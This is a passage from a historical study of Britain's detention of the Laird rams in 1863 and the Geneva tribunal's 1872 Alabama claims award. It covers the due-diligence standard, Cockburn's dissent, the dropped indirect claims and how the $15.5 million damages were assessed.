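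Adams did not know this when, on 5 September, he wrote the best-known note of the dispute. He told Russell that one of the ironclads was about to leave on a hostile mission against the United States, and that he hardly needed to point out that "this is war". In the *Diary of Charles Francis Adams, 1863*, however, he wrote that he intended the note only to gain time, and that he had withheld the part of his instructions describing what Washington would do if the ships sailed. After sending the note, he received a reply to his earlier ones, in which Russell said that the government was giving the matter earnest and anxious consideration.

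On the 8th Russell told Adams in a short official note, reprinted as *John Russell to Charles Francis Adams, September 8, 1863*, that instructions had gone out to prevent the ships' departure. Adams wrote that he had hardly felt greater relief in the Trent affair of 1861, when a Union captain took two Confederate envoys off a British mail steamer and nearly caused a war. He saw that the order of the letters would make people think his had forced the decision, but in his diary he declined to take credit.

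The dates support him on the narrow point, because Russell gave the order two days before Adams wrote of war. E. D. Adams explains Russell's silence by his correspondence with Lairds. Russell was writing to the firm as if the government had not yet decided, hoping for an admission about the owner, and he did not want the decision to leak through the American legation. Lairds refused to give the information on the 8th, and the next day the government told the firm not to send the ships out on a trial trip, which is how the Alabama had left. Officials watched the rams for five weeks and formally seized them in mid-October.

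Russell had little legal basis for detaining the rams. He wrote to Palmerston that he had ordered the detention because the contractors' conduct was so suspicious, and that the government's legal adviser agreed with it as a measure "of policy though not of strict law". He argued that even if the Crown had to pay damages, it would have satisfied public opinion in both countries. Palmerston consulted the law officers himself, found no lawful ground for interfering with the ships, and suggested buying them for the navy. Henry Adams, his father's private secretary at the legation, quotes this exchange in his memoir, in the chapter *The Battle of the Rams*, reproduced by Standard Ebooks.

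Russell suggested that the Admiralty offer to buy the rams. He reasoned that the navy would get its money's worth if Bravay accepted, and that a refusal would suggest the Confederates already owned the ships. The Admiralty bought both in 1864 and named them Scorpion and Wivern. Historians usually give the price as £220,000. The purchase also ended Lairds' claim for damages, so no court ever decided whether the detention was lawful. Some took this as an admission that the Crown had no case. E. D. Adams thought that ministers wanted to avoid committing Britain on the law while the American claims over the Alabama were still open. Both explanations could be true, since a government that expected to win would have had less reason to avoid a judgment.

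### Why ministers changed course

E. D. Adams argued that the real decision came in April, in response to an American threat other than the one in the note of 5 September. In early March 1863 Congress had passed a bill allowing the President to license privateers. Seward said they would hunt raiders such as the Alabama, but Lyons and Russell did not believe that private ships could do this. The Confederacy also had almost no merchant ships for them to capture. Lyons and Russell concluded that the privateers would stop British merchant ships on suspicion of running the blockade, and that war might follow. Seward told Lyons on 9 March that only good news from England could calm American anger enough to avoid the measure.

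The timing fits the view that American threats influenced the seizure. Adams presented Seward's demand for an assurance about the ships on 26 March, and four days later Russell took up the Alexandra's case. When the news of her seizure reached Washington, Seward told Lyons that the privateering plan was at rest. Lyons had written privately on 13 April that the ships should be stopped without letting Americans think that they had "gained their point by threats". His wish to avoid that impression suggests that the threats had some effect.

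E. D. Adams, however, misdates one of his main documents. He dates the letter about policy and strict law 3 April, while Henry Adams dates it 3 September. September must be right, because Russell says in the letter that he has ordered the detention of the ironclads, and nobody detained them in April. Without that letter, the evidence for April shows a smaller change. Russell told Lyons on 7 April that officials had orders to watch suspicious ships and stop them "when evidence can be procured". The government had decided to look for evidence and test the law, but had not yet decided to act without evidence, as it did with the rams.

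The course of the war is a weaker explanation. In the autumn of 1862, when the Confederacy seemed to be winning, Palmerston and Russell discussed offering mediation and then recognising it as a state. Rhodes (1910), in *History of the United States, v.4*, conjectured that they gave this up after learning indirectly that Adams had orders to suspend his mission if Britain recognised the South. He suggested a plausible chain of friends and colleagues who might have passed this on, but he had no document to show that they did. In July 1863 the Union won at Gettysburg and Vicksburg, and Henry Adams thought that these victories gave his father the strength to confront the ministry. They may have made it easier to detain the rams, but they came three months after the seizure of the Alexandra and so cannot explain it.

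Russell wrote to Lyons in December 1862 that the Alabama's proceedings were enough to anger a more temperate nation than the Americans, and that he owed "a grudge to the Liverpool people" for it. On 27 March 1863 he advised Palmerston to tell the House of Commons that the government disapproved of such evasions of the law. Palmerston defended the government's conduct instead. In the same debate John Laird said he would rather be remembered as the builder of a dozen Alabamas than as a man who set class against class. The House cheered the remark, which was aimed at the radical member John Bright. Public meetings pressed ministers to seize ships that spring, but Parliament did not. On 6 April about six thousand people in Manchester applauded the seizure of the Alexandra.

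British shipowners had the more practical worry that in Britain's next war an enemy could have commerce raiders built in neutral ports. On 9 June a group of them in Liverpool asked the Foreign Office to strengthen the Act if necessary. The Foreign Office answered that the law was adequate if somebody produced proof. The Times made the shipowners' argument in a long editorial on 3 September, the day of Russell's order. Its editor was close to Palmerston, so E. D. Adams inferred that the paper was preparing the public. By the following February even the Conservatives, who accused Russell of giving way to American threats, said he had been right to stop the rams.

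Fear of war best explains the timing, because each step the government took came soon after American pressure. The shipowners' argument helps to explain why an order of doubtful legality met so little resistance at home, since it let the government defend the detention as protection for British trade rather than only as a concession to the United States.

### What the rams meant for the Alabama claims

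The American side could use the rams as proof that Britain had always had effective means to stop such ships. The Act was the same in July 1862 as in September 1863. In the Alabama's case, officials had Passmore's oath and an opinion from the law officers that the Act allowed a seizure, whereas in the rams' case the law officers thought there was no evidence fit for a court. Yet ministers kept the rams in port by giving orders to the builder, putting the ships under watch, accepting the risk of damages and finally buying them. They could have done all of this in 1862. Henry Adams saw Palmerston's offer to buy the rams as decisive proof of "criminal negligence" in the past.

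Britain could answer that Russell had gone beyond the law and had said so at the time. A court had just ruled against the Crown over the Alexandra. A neutral that does more than its duty to avoid a war does not admit that it owed as much before. If it did, governments would have good reason never to do more than the law required. No rule obliged a neutral to buy every suspicious warship in its yards. The rams were also a greater danger than any single raider, and by 1863 the government knew more than it had when the Alabama sailed, before any ship built in Britain for the Confederacy had captured anything.

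British practice before the war was too confused to help either side much. In 1843 Mexico, then at war with Texas, ordered two warships in Britain. The government first let Mexico buy naval guns for them and later made one of the ships give up her equipment, while the other left fully equipped. Ministers could make a ship disarm, but they had no settled view of when they should.

The British answer is convincing on the purchase of the rams but less so on their detention. Detaining them was exceptional because of the law officers' view in September 1863, but the same officers had taken the opposite view of the Alabama in July 1862, so seizing her would only have required following their advice. Nor could Britain use Pollock's ruling to excuse what officials did eleven months before he gave it. The ruling is better evidence of what would have happened later in court. The owners might well have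 won the Alabama back, but a trial and appeals as long as the Alexandra's would have kept her at Liverpool until the spring of 1864, a few months before the Kearsarge sank her.

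## What the Geneva tribunal meant by due diligence

The treaty's first and third rules obliged a neutral government to use due diligence, but the two governments had not defined the phrase. On 25 July 1872 the arbitrators asked counsel for further argument on it. British counsel began their answer, *Argument of Her Britannic Majesty's Counsel*, printed in The London Gazette, by arguing that nobody can judge whether a state has defaulted without knowing the ground, nature and extent of its obligation. American counsel objected, in a reply held by the Office of the Historian, that the British had argued the question so broadly that it amounted to the whole case. They thought the British were trying to reduce the duty Britain had owed.

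If due diligence meant the care that officials ordinarily took, Britain could defend most of what the Liverpool customs did about the Alabama before the sworn statements arrived, but it could defend very little if it had to use every means in its power.

### The definitions each side offered

In its printed Case, the United States asked for care that matched the importance of the matter and the neutral's "dignity and strength". In its view, a neutral had to use active vigilance, and every other means in its power, to keep belligerents from violating its soil. The neutral also had to deter "designing men", take the most energetic measures to discover their plans, and use all its means to stop any plan it learned of. The United States added that Britain had already admitted a duty of this extent. Cockburn quoted the passage in his dissent and replied that it assumed the answer to the question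 in dispute.

The American definition combines a demand for effort with a demand for results. It requires a neutral to use all available means, which a neutral could do and still fail to stop a ship, but it also requires a diligence that "shall" prevent any violation of neutral soil. Cockburn thought this made the neutral responsible for the outcome.

Britain replied in its Counter-Case that a government's duty to use all the means in its power meant using the available means honestly, with reasonable care and activity. The government did not become liable whenever somebody could show that it had lost an hour or had not tried a measure that might have worked. The Counter-Case also distinguished an open military expedition, which a government can see and stop by force, from the purchase of a ship whose illegality depends on a hidden intention. It argued that a neutral did not have to keep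 "a constant and minute espionage over ordinary transactions of commerce" for the benefit of a belligerent whose war it had not chosen.

British counsel judged due diligence by how a government managed its own affairs. They argued in The Gazette that a state could generally rely on the administrative methods and legal procedures that experience had shown to be just and sufficient at home, and that a foreign government could not accuse it of negligence for using the same methods when foreigners were injured.

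Britain and the United States disagreed less than they appeared to about whether a stronger neutral owed more diligence. Cockburn objected that the Americans wanted one measure of diligence for a powerful state and another for a weak one, but a British-style test, which asks whether a government used the means it had, would also require more of a state with a large navy and a customs officer in every port. The two sides disagreed more about whether a serious danger to a foreign state obliged a government to depart from its routine. In July 1862 the papers on the Alabama passed between the customs, the Treasury, the Foreign Office and the law officers in the ordinary way. Britain could call that diligent because the system usually worked, but the Americans could answer that a ship ready to sail within hours was not a usual case.

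### In exact proportion to the risks

The four arbitrators who signed the award held that neutral governments must exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" to which their failure might expose either belligerent. They adopted the American idea that care must match the danger, but did not mention the neutral's dignity and strength. They added that the circumstances of the American war called for Britain to show "all possible solicitude" for the rights and duties in its proclamation of neutrality.

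The arbitrators did not explain how to measure risk, which could mean the size of the possible loss or that loss multiplied by its likelihood. They did not say whether a tribunal should judge risk by what officials could have estimated at the time or by the damage a ship later did. They also said nothing about the cost of precautions or the rights of a shipbuilder who turns out to be innocent.

An invented example shows why these omissions matter. Suppose a raider would destroy $5 million worth of shipping. Customs officers can spend $200 to inspect a ship, question her crew and ask the embassies whether their governments ordered her. If they seize an innocent ship, the government must pay her owner $30,000.

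| What officials have | Chance that the ship is a raider | Expected loss if she sails | Cost of inspection | Expected compensation if officers seize her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passing rumour | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $200 | $29,970 |
| A detailed letter from a consul | 1 in 50 | $100,000 | $200 | $29,400 |
| Sworn statements from the crew | 1 in 2 | $2,500,000 | $200 | $15,000 |

Even when officials have only a rumour, inspecting the ship costs little compared with the expected loss. The inspection does not stop the ship by itself, but it may give officials better evidence or clear an innocent builder, so a government has little excuse for skipping it. Seizing the ship on a rumour is disproportionate because it costs about six times the expected loss.

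The consul's letter is the difficult case. On these figures, seizure is worthwhile whenever the chance that the ship is a raider exceeds about 1 in 170, so the government should seize her even though forty-nine out of fifty such ships are innocent. But few people would call a 1 in 50 chance "reasonable ground to believe", the phrase in the treaty's first rule. If officials decided by risk alone, they would have to seize ships on evidence that the rule treats as too weak.

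It makes better sense if the risk determines how thoroughly officials must investigate and the evidence determines when they may seize a ship. With only the consul's letter, they would have to inspect the ship, watch her and look for witnesses. They would seize her once they had something like the sailors' statements. This reading fits the finding on the Alabama, in which the arbitrators blamed Britain for taking no effective measures "in due time" but did not say that the first rumours justified a seizure. But they never stated this as a rule, and a later tribunal could make seizure depend on the risk as well.

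The sum also adds together costs that fall on different people. The neutral's taxpayers pay the $30,000, while the owners of the belligerent's ships avoid the loss. This gives some force to British counsel's complaint that neutrality is a burden forced on a state by other people's quarrels. The arbitrators counted only the belligerents' risks in their formula, so on its face a neutral's own costs could never reduce what it had to do.

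The formula also creates a problem for impartiality. The Union had a large merchant fleet and the Confederacy almost none, so a raider built for the Confederacy threatened far more shipping than one built for the Union. Officials who matched their care to the risk would have watched Confederate orders more closely. They could have defended this as applying the same test to both sides, but Confederate agents would have seen it as partiality.

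The reference to the proclamation raised another dispute. The United States argued, in the Office of the Historian's *The duties which Great Britain, as a Neutral, should have observed*, that the proclamation, however hastily issued, recognised that Britain had to perform a neutral's duties. Cockburn answered that a royal proclamation only reminds subjects of the existing law and cannot add to it. This one also warned against carrying contraband and breaking the blockade, he noted, which the government had no duty to stop. The arbitrators required Britain to show solicitude for its duties as a government, but given Cockburn's point, those duties cannot have included preventing every act that the Queen had warned her subjects to avoid.

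### Weak law as a defence

The arbitrators held that Britain could not justify a failure in due diligence by pleading the "insufficiency of the legal means of action which it possessed". They included this among their reasons on the Alabama but worded it broadly enough to cover any ship.

According to British counsel in The Gazette, the Americans made two alternative arguments, either of which would put Britain at fault. They contended that the Crown already had a prerogative power to stop people and ships when there was reason to think they were about to be used against a friendly state. If the Crown had no such power, they said, this defect in British law was itself a lack of diligence.

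British counsel replied that the President of the United States and the ministers of the Crown had only the executive power that the law gave them. Any judgment of a government's diligence therefore had to take account of its laws, provided those laws made just and reasonable provision for its international duties. If a foreign state could demand more, they argued, it could dictate legislation to its neighbours. International disputes would then be decided on "a universal hypothesis of absolute and arbitrary power", although most civilised nations had rejected such power at home.

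Cockburn disputed American counsel's argument that their law was stronger because it let the President use the army and navy to prevent offences, while the British Act only punished offenders through the courts. He read the American section as a power to use force where someone resisted the law, and said the ship still had to go before a court afterwards. Congress first passed the section in 1794, after a French vice-consul at Boston used force to take a suspected ship back from American officials.

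He relied on the Supreme Court's decision in Gelston v Hoyt. A shipowner had sued a civil officer for seizing and detaining his ship, and the court rejected the officer's plea that the President had ordered it. Justice Joseph Story explained that Congress had meant the President's power for extraordinary occasions that needed military force, not to shield an officer who could have used ordinary civil means. An American officer who made a wrongful seizure could therefore face the same kind of claim that the British customs solicitor feared in 1862. This is a good answer on the President's power, but it does not address the separate power to detain suspicious armed ships that Congress had given to customs collectors, for which the British Act had no equivalent.

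Britain's position also weakened any plea based on its statute. British counsel said in The Gazette that the government had always acted on the wider reading of the Foreign Enlistment Act, both before and after the Alexandra case. Cockburn agreed that the difference between equipping and arming had never stopped the government from acting. With the Florida and the Alabama, he wrote, the only question had been whether there was enough evidence that the ship was intended for a belligerent. If that is right, the gap in section 7 did not cause either escape, and the defence rested on the need for evidence.

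He also conceded that a government should have legal power to prevent a breach of neutrality when it knows, or has reasonable ground to believe, that one is coming. He disagreed with the majority about how much more power a free country could give its officials. The arbitrators did not answer the argument about arbitrary power, but their holding does not require a state to adopt such power. A state can let officers detain a ship briefly and compensate the owner if they are wrong. If its constitution forbids even that, the state can leave it unchanged and pay for the damage the ship causes.

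An earlier letter from Russell supported both sides. In February 1865 he complained to three Confederate envoys about the recruiting of sailors in Britain. The Office of the Historian's text of the American Case quotes him as saying that such tricks might evade the penalties of existing law, "nay, of any law that could be enacted", but that the offence to the Crown remained the same. The Americans could cite the letter to show that an act might violate British neutrality without breaking a British statute, while Britain could cite it to show that no statute would have stopped every ship.

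### Commissions, courtesy and notice

After leaving Britain, a raider received a Confederate commission, which gave it a claim to the status of a warship. The arbitrators held that the commission did not cancel the effects of an earlier breach of neutrality, because a wrongdoer could not use the completion of his fraud to prove his innocence. Otherwise, Britain's duty to act against the Alabama would have ended off Terceira, where the ship was commissioned.

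Most governments had behaved differently during the war. The British side pointed out in The Gazette that France, Spain, the Netherlands, Brazil and other countries had always received Confederate cruisers as public ships of war. In June 1863 the Brazilian foreign minister, the Marquis d'Abrantes, told the American minister that the Florida bore the flag and commission of the Confederate States. He would not treat her as a pirate merely because she was the Alabama's consort.

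Brazil's arbitrator, Itajubá, nevertheless supported seizure by Britain. In a passage quoted in the commentary printed by Trans-Lex, he wrote that a neutral which detains a returning ship only prevents the belligerent from profiting by a fraud committed in the neutral's territory, while a neutral that does nothing lets the other belligerent question its good faith. The two Brazilian positions are compatible because the Florida was not built or armed in Brazil. The Confederates had used British territory, which gave Britain a grievance that other neutrals did not share. This is the best reason for treating Britain differently from France or Spain.

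The arbitrators also had to explain why a warship's usual immunity in a foreign port did not protect the cruiser. They called this immunity a courtesy between nations that nobody could invoke to protect acts that violated neutrality. A state can withdraw a courtesy, but it would normally warn the other state first. A captain who had been welcomed into Port Royal or Cape Town could fairly complain if the governor seized his ship without warning.

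The arbitrators answered that complaint by holding that no previous notice was necessary when a vessel "carries with it its own condemnation". In their view, the Alabama's captain knew how she had left Liverpool and had no innocent expectation to protect. The phrase gives a colonial governor no way to recognise such a ship. William Evarts, for the United States, had argued in The Gazette that a ship's purpose is not necessarily evident during construction, so the treaty required reasonable ground for belief. For a finished ship, he said, a duty of due diligence was enough protection for the neutral.

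The phrase fits the Alabama well, because her origin was well known by the time she reached Jamaica. It fits the Florida less well, because a court at Nassau had already released her, and any officer who looked into her history would have found that judgment. It fits the Shenandoah least well, because the tribunal found no British failure before she reached Melbourne and did not say that the authorities there should have seized her on arrival.

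### Cockburn's dissent

Cockburn declined to assent when the arbitrators signed the award on 14 September. According to the protocol in The Gazette, the tribunal ordered that the grounds of his own decision go on the record. The Gazette published his paper ten days later. *Lord Cockburn's Vindications*, a colonial newspaper report on Papers Past, put the paper's length at 253 pages of close print and said that readers were almost as interested in it as in the judgment. The commentary printed by Trans-Lex calculated that it was three times as long as the other four arbitrators' opinions combined.

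Cockburn began by objecting to the arbitrators' task. He argued that a state can owe redress only for breaking an obligation that existed at the time, and that the treaty had created this one afterwards. He thought the Americans had virtually admitted this, since there was no need to promise to observe the rules in future and invite other nations to adopt them if they were already law. The British commissioners in Washington had offered to submit the law and the facts together, but the Americans had refused to arbitrate unless the two sides agreed the principles first. Cockburn regretted that outcome but accepted that the arbitrators had to apply the rules as though they had bound Britain during the war.

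Cockburn then tried to give due diligence a fixed legal meaning, so that each arbitrator would not apply his own. International lawyers had hardly discussed the term, so he turned to private law. Seventeenth-century jurists had divided fault into gross, ordinary and slight, each with its own level of required care. The drafters of the French code replaced this scheme with a single standard, the care of a good head of a family, and Austrian law and most German scholars followed. Story and the English judges had adopted much the same standard, the care of a man of ordinary prudence. Cockburn applied this standard to states, so that one nation could expect from another the diligence of "a well-regulated, wise, and conscientious government", acting according to its institutions and its ordinary way of doing business.

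Cockburn's standard is clearer than the majority's, because a judge can compare what officials did with what competent officials usually do. It is closer to the majority's than he suggested, because a prudent man takes more care with gunpowder than with coal. Cockburn agreed that its application must depend on the circumstances of each case, and he quoted Story, who said that the standard stays the same in principle but varies with the facts. Unlike the majority, he allowed for the costs and habits of government as well as the danger.

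He held that a government needed a law that forbade breaches of neutrality and punished them adequately, and reasonable means of prevention, which it had to use to find out whether someone was about to break the law and to stop them. He would not require a government to change its constitution, interrogate suspects or reorganise its offices because foreigners had gone to war. Nor did he think a government negligent merely because a system that had protected the revenue and preserved neutrality in earlier wars failed against a new method of evasion. He noted that nobody had complained of breaches of the British Act until American citizens found new ways round it.

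His answers on particular failures were the most protective of neutrals:

- **Errors of judgment.** A government acting in good faith was not liable for them unless they were so obvious that they amounted to gross negligence.
- **Delay.** Unnecessary and prolonged delay was inconsistent with diligence, but time reasonably spent on inquiry or lost by accident was not negligence.
- **Weak evidence.** A government should not seize a ship when it knew that it could not prove its case. The court would have to release her, and a failed prosecution would weaken respect for the law.
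- **Mistakes by judges.** Ministers who had brought a ship before the proper court had done all they could, because they could not interfere with the judge.
- **Subordinate officers.** It was unreasonable to hold a government liable for their negligence, above all in distant colonies, unless it later approved what they had done.

Two of these answers do not fit his own standard. He had rejected degrees of fault in favour of ordinary prudence, but he applied a test of gross negligence to errors of judgment. A prudent official can make a mistake without being negligent, but the ordinary test already allows for that. The exception for subordinates is worse, because a state acts only through its officers. A collector at Liverpool and governors in the colonies dealt with the cruisers. If their negligence never counted as the state's, a belligerent would have a remedy only for failures by ministers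 in London.

His argument about evidence is stronger, because the rule he proposed would protect builders from officials who seize ships to please a powerful foreign government. He was less convincing when he called such seizures useless, since the Crown had kept the Alexandra in port for a year even though it lost the case.

Cockburn's own test also led him to find against Britain on the Alabama. He wrote that it was "impossible to say" that the British authorities had shown due diligence over her. He held that a government must use its means to inform itself, so officials could not simply wait for the American consul to bring proof. The case against Britain on this ship therefore did not depend on the majority's formula. On the Florida, his tolerance of official error separated him from the others.

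The tone of Cockburn's paper damaged its authority. He twice described himself as "in some sense the representative of Great Britain", accused American counsel of misrepresenting facts and exploiting the tribunal's supposed ignorance, and wrote that the American Case seemed to pour out "the pent-up venom of national and personal hate". Hamilton Fish, the American secretary of state, said that the American agent would have objected to the paper if he had seen it at Geneva. The commentator concluded that Cockburn had given up the character of a judge for that of an advocate. That criticism is fair, and it is a reason to treat his account of the facts with care, but his temper does not invalidate his questions about evidence and official error.

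### The opinions of the other four

All five arbitrators wrote opinions, which the Office of the Historian's *Opinions of the arbitrators* lists separately. The four who signed the award reached its general formula through different reasoning.

Sclopis paid most attention to the surrounding circumstances. According to Cockburn, he liked to cite the maxim *ex facto jus oritur*, that law arises out of the facts. He did not consider the British government hostile to the Union, but he thought that "its watchfulness seemed to fail" at times. The Confederacy had agents in England, large commercial houses in Liverpool openly favoured the South, and even ministers had publicly doubted that the Union could be restored. Sclopis thought these conditions must have influenced at least part of the population, so the government owed "a diligence equal to the occasion". His reasoning gives the majority's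 formula practical content, because the relevant danger was partly local and ministers could read about it in the newspapers. He also differed from Cockburn in holding the home government responsible for its colonial officers.

Adams was more concerned with whether a government took the initiative. He complained that ministers had followed a passive policy over the Florida, and the same complaint applied to the Alabama. On this view, a neutral can be negligent without ill will. Cockburn denied that the British government had been partial, but agreed that partiality tends to produce a lack of diligence and could decide a doubtful case.

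Adams wrote that an arbitrator must state "the exact truth without fear or favor". The commentary, which traced his conduct through published and unpublished records, found no instance of partiality. His votes to clear Britain over the Georgia and the early voyage of the Shenandoah support that judgment, although he voted against Britain on the Retribution when the majority did not.

Itajubá gave no opinion on British feeling. He was strict about a ship that returned to the neutral's ports after a fraud. But when he cleared the authorities at Melbourne, he considered what they could have done as well as the danger, although the general formula mentions only the danger.

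Jakob Stämpfli, the Swiss arbitrator, started from the uncertainty of the law. Cockburn reported him as reasoning that nations had often changed their practice and that jurists still disagreed. If he understood Stämpfli rightly, Cockburn wrote, this meant that there was no international law at all and the arbitrators could follow "some intuitive perception of right and wrong". That caution was necessary, because someone who finds general practice too uncertain to decide a case may sensibly rely on the three rules that the parties had written down. Stämpfli also did not treat every loss as Britain's fault, as his limited finding on the Retribution shows.

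### Strict liability, hindsight and evidence

Cockburn feared that the majority's standard would come close to strict liability, which is responsibility for harm without proof of fault. The wording gives him some support, because a demand for "all possible solicitude" leaves a government few excusable failures if the danger is great enough. American counsel had wanted to go further on the second rule, which covered the use of ports. They argued in The Gazette that the tribunal must condemn a cruiser under that rule if the facts were proved and the evidence did not show due diligence. Britain would then have had to prove its own care.

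The tribunal's decisions do not fit strict liability. All five arbitrators cleared Britain over the Georgia, which had left the Clyde and received guns from a British port, and over the Shenandoah's conduct before it reached Melbourne. Under a strict rule, Britain would have had to pay for both. The tribunal's reasons on the Alabama also concern Britain's conduct, such as its late orders to detain the ship and its poor pursuit. The tribunal came closer to strict liability when deciding the consequences of a breach. Once the arbitrators had found negligence, they held Britain responsible for the Florida's whole career and for everything the Shenandoah did after taking on about forty men at Melbourne.

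One charge against the tribunal is that it applied the standard after the fact. British counsel argued in The Gazette that before the Alabama sailed, no authority had treated the sale of an unarmed warship as less lawful than the sale of other munitions. Ferdinando Galiani had argued in the eighteenth century that a neutral should not sell a ship already armed for war, but three other writers on the law of nations, Lampredi, Azuni and Wheaton, rejected even that view. But Britain had agreed to the rules. Its counsel described them, in another paper printed in The Gazette, as a voluntary undertaking that applied retrospectively, and Cockburn accepted that the arbitrators must give them full effect. He also observed that the rule on fitting out used the same terms as the Foreign Enlistment Act, so officials in 1862 already knew that they had to prevent such work.

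The proportionality formula is more open to the charge because it was not in the treaty. Britain had agreed to due diligence and learned at Geneva that this meant diligence in exact proportion to the risks. But Cockburn's standard of ordinary prudence was not in the treaty either, and both governments accepted that the arbitrators would define the term when they submitted it to them undefined. Britain's complaint is also weaker because she failed Cockburn's test too, so the choice of definition did not decide the Alabama case.

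The objection about evidence is the hardest to answer. If a government had to act on a consul's suspicions, every builder would be at the mercy of the belligerent with the most active agents. The objection is easy to answer in the Alabama's case, because officials had sworn statements and then an opinion from the law officers before she left British waters. Adams's point about initiative provides a more general answer, that a lack of evidence excuses a government only if it has looked for some, and Cockburn accepted a duty to inquire.

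The Florida is a harder case for this reply, because nobody had given sworn evidence of her purpose before she left Liverpool. The majority did not name any measure that officials should have taken. Once the Italian prime minister had said that he knew nothing of her, officials could have asked the builders for the contract and delayed her papers while they waited. It is doubtful that a court would then have upheld a seizure, and the arbitrators did not say what Britain should have done if the builders had refused to answer.

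## What Britain had to pay

The arbitrators voted four to one to order Great Britain to pay the United States $15,500,000 in gold. Article VII of the treaty allowed them to fix one sum for all the claims, while Article X allowed them to have a board of assessors set an amount for each ship. They chose the single sum to avoid further argument, and the treaty gave Britain twelve months to pay it in coin. They also declared every claim finally settled, including any that had not been presented, so the American government could not later seek more money for an owner whose claim had been left out.

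The arbitrators ordered Britain only to pay. They did not tell it to amend the Foreign Enlistment Act, supervise its shipyards or punish anyone, and they named no builder. The treaty allowed them only to decide whether Britain had failed in its duties and how much it owed.

### The claims that nearly ended the arbitration

In the Case it delivered in December 1871, the United States claimed three kinds of wider loss, known as the indirect claims, in addition to the value of ships and cargoes. Owners had transferred American merchant ships to the British flag to escape the raiders, merchants had paid higher insurance premiums, and the raiders had allegedly prolonged the war and added to its cost. The United States put no figure on these losses and left the arbitrators to estimate them.

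The last claim could have ruined British finances if the tribunal had accepted it. Even a tenth of the Union's spending on the war would have been more than £80 million, and the British government spent about £70 million a year. Both governments had circulated their cases widely to win public support, according to the Library of Congress account, so the British public soon knew of the demand.

Early in February 1872 the British government objected that the tribunal had no authority over American claims for indirect losses, such as the cost of a longer war. In correspondence printed in The Gazette, it argued that Articles VII and X required the arbitrators to assess Britain's liability ship by ship, which nobody could do when the harm was a longer war. It added that its commissioners in Washington had objected to vaguer wording because it might let such claims in. Hamilton Fish replied that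 the United States had not specifically demanded payment for these losses, but had presented them for the arbitrators to take "into equitable consideration" when they fixed a single sum.

The treaty did not clearly settle the point. Article I covered claims arising from the acts of the cruisers, and higher insurance premiums did arise from those acts in the ordinary sense. The governments also disagreed about who should decide. The Americans said the tribunal should rule on its own powers. Britain replied that a state is bound only on matters it has agreed to submit, so it would take no part in any proceeding on these claims. The American position would have let the tribunal enlarge its own powers, and the British position would have let either government remove any claim it expected to lose.

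In March, The Spectator's *News of the Week* described the American reply as conciliatory in tone but firm in refusing to withdraw the claims. It also reported that Washington might accept a £4 million ceiling on all its claims. The two governments then negotiated over an additional article to the treaty, under which the President would make no claim for indirect losses at Geneva. The Spectator had feared the arbitrators might still declare that Britain had prolonged the war, even if they awarded no money for it, but in early June it thought a House of Lords debate had removed this danger. The governments had not agreed on the article when the tribunal met on 15 June.

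### The statement of 19 June 1872

The British agent, Lord Tenterden, asked the tribunal to adjourn, possibly until the following February, so that the governments could finish negotiating. He did not deliver the British argument due that day. The arbitrators thought a long adjournment might achieve nothing and end the arbitration.

On 19 June the arbitrators made a statement of their own. According to the extracts that the prime minister, William Gladstone, read to the House of Commons, recorded in Hansard, they declined to say whether the treaty covered the indirect claims. But they said they had concluded, "individually and collectively", that under international law such claims were no good foundation for compensation between nations. They would exclude the claims even if both governments agreed that the tribunal could decide them.

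Each side could accept this without admitting that it had misread the treaty. The United States had wanted the tribunal to judge the claims, and the arbitrators had done so in substance. Britain had wanted the claims out of the case, and it had not had to argue about them before the tribunal. On 25 June the American agent said that his government would not press them further. Two days later Britain withdrew its request for an adjournment and asked permission to submit its argument late.

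Gladstone told the Commons that the arbitrators had acted on their own initiative, without prompting from Britain. Historians generally say, however, that Adams and the two governments' agents worked out the solution in private beforehand.

Percy Wyndham, a member of Parliament, thought Britain had given up future rights of its own in return for the solution. He asked whether Britain could still claim for its wider losses if the Fenians, Irish-American nationalists who had raided Canada from the United States, did so again during a British war. Gladstone answered that the arbitrators had spoken only about the three kinds of claim that the United States had listed. That is the better reading of their words, but they gave no reasons, so a later government could not tell which other losses were too remote. They excluded the higher insurance premiums and the cost of a longer war in the same sentence,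 although the premiums were easier to measure.

### Counting ships and cargoes

After the tribunal found against Britain over three ships, the American counsel, Evarts, Cushing and Waite, summarised the US claims for those ships. They added interest at 7 per cent a year. The table rounds their figures to millions of dollars.

| Raider | Losses claimed | Interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 6.56 | 4.74 | 11.30 |
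| Florida | 4.62 | 3.26 | 7.87 |
| Shenandoah, after Melbourne | 3.66 | 2.12 | 5.79 |
| All three | 14.84 | 10.12 | 24.96 |

British estimates of the losses were far lower than American ones. In a comparison printed in The London Gazette, the British figure for the Shenandoah was $1.17 million, less than a third of the American figure.

Part of the gap came from double claims. When an insurer pays an owner for a lost ship, the owner has recovered that part of his loss, and the insurer can claim the amount from whoever is liable. In the American list, both sometimes claimed it. For the Union Jack, an owner named Potter first asked for $7,584 after deducting his insurance. He later asked for $34,526 without deducting it, while the insurers claimed the $32,014 they had paid.

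*Argument of Sir Roundell Palmer on the claim of the United States* compared the lists that the American government compiled in 1866 with those it gave the tribunal in 1872. In one example, which Palmer quoted from a report by two British experts, the claim for the Ocean Rover rose from $10,400 to more than $193,000, entirely through double claims. Palmer accused the claimants of deliberately overstating their losses to leave room for deductions. As a law officer in July 1862, he had advised seizing the Alabama. His role as one of the British counsel at Geneva is a reason for caution, but the figures came from the Americans' own lists.

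The arbitrators struck out all double claims and allowed freight, the price of carrying a cargo, only at its net value. A shipowner who loses a ship partway through a voyage loses the freight but no longer has to pay wages, food and port charges for the rest of the voyage, so recovering the gross freight would leave him better off than if the ship had arrived. The freight claim for the Highlander grew from $6,000 to more than $68,000, although she was carrying no cargo when she was captured.

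Palmer also objected that the claims were stated in paper money. The United States had stopped redeeming its notes for gold during the war, and by his figures eleven paper dollars then bought what eight gold dollars did. A ship worth $8,000 in gold would therefore appear in the claims at $11,000, and if Britain paid that sum in gold, the owner would gain $3,000. Palmer put the gain at 27 per cent, which is its share of the inflated claim, but it was about 38 per cent of the real loss. The arbitrators did not mention this point in the award, and the final sum does not show whether they allowed for it.

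### Ten years of interest

Interest made up about two-fifths of the American total. Counsel charged it for ten years and two months on the Alabama's captures and for eight years and five months on the Shenandoah's. Since the Shenandoah left Melbourne in February 1865, the interest on its captures ran until at least July 1873, after the date of the award. Counsel were probably charging interest up to the time they expected Britain to pay.

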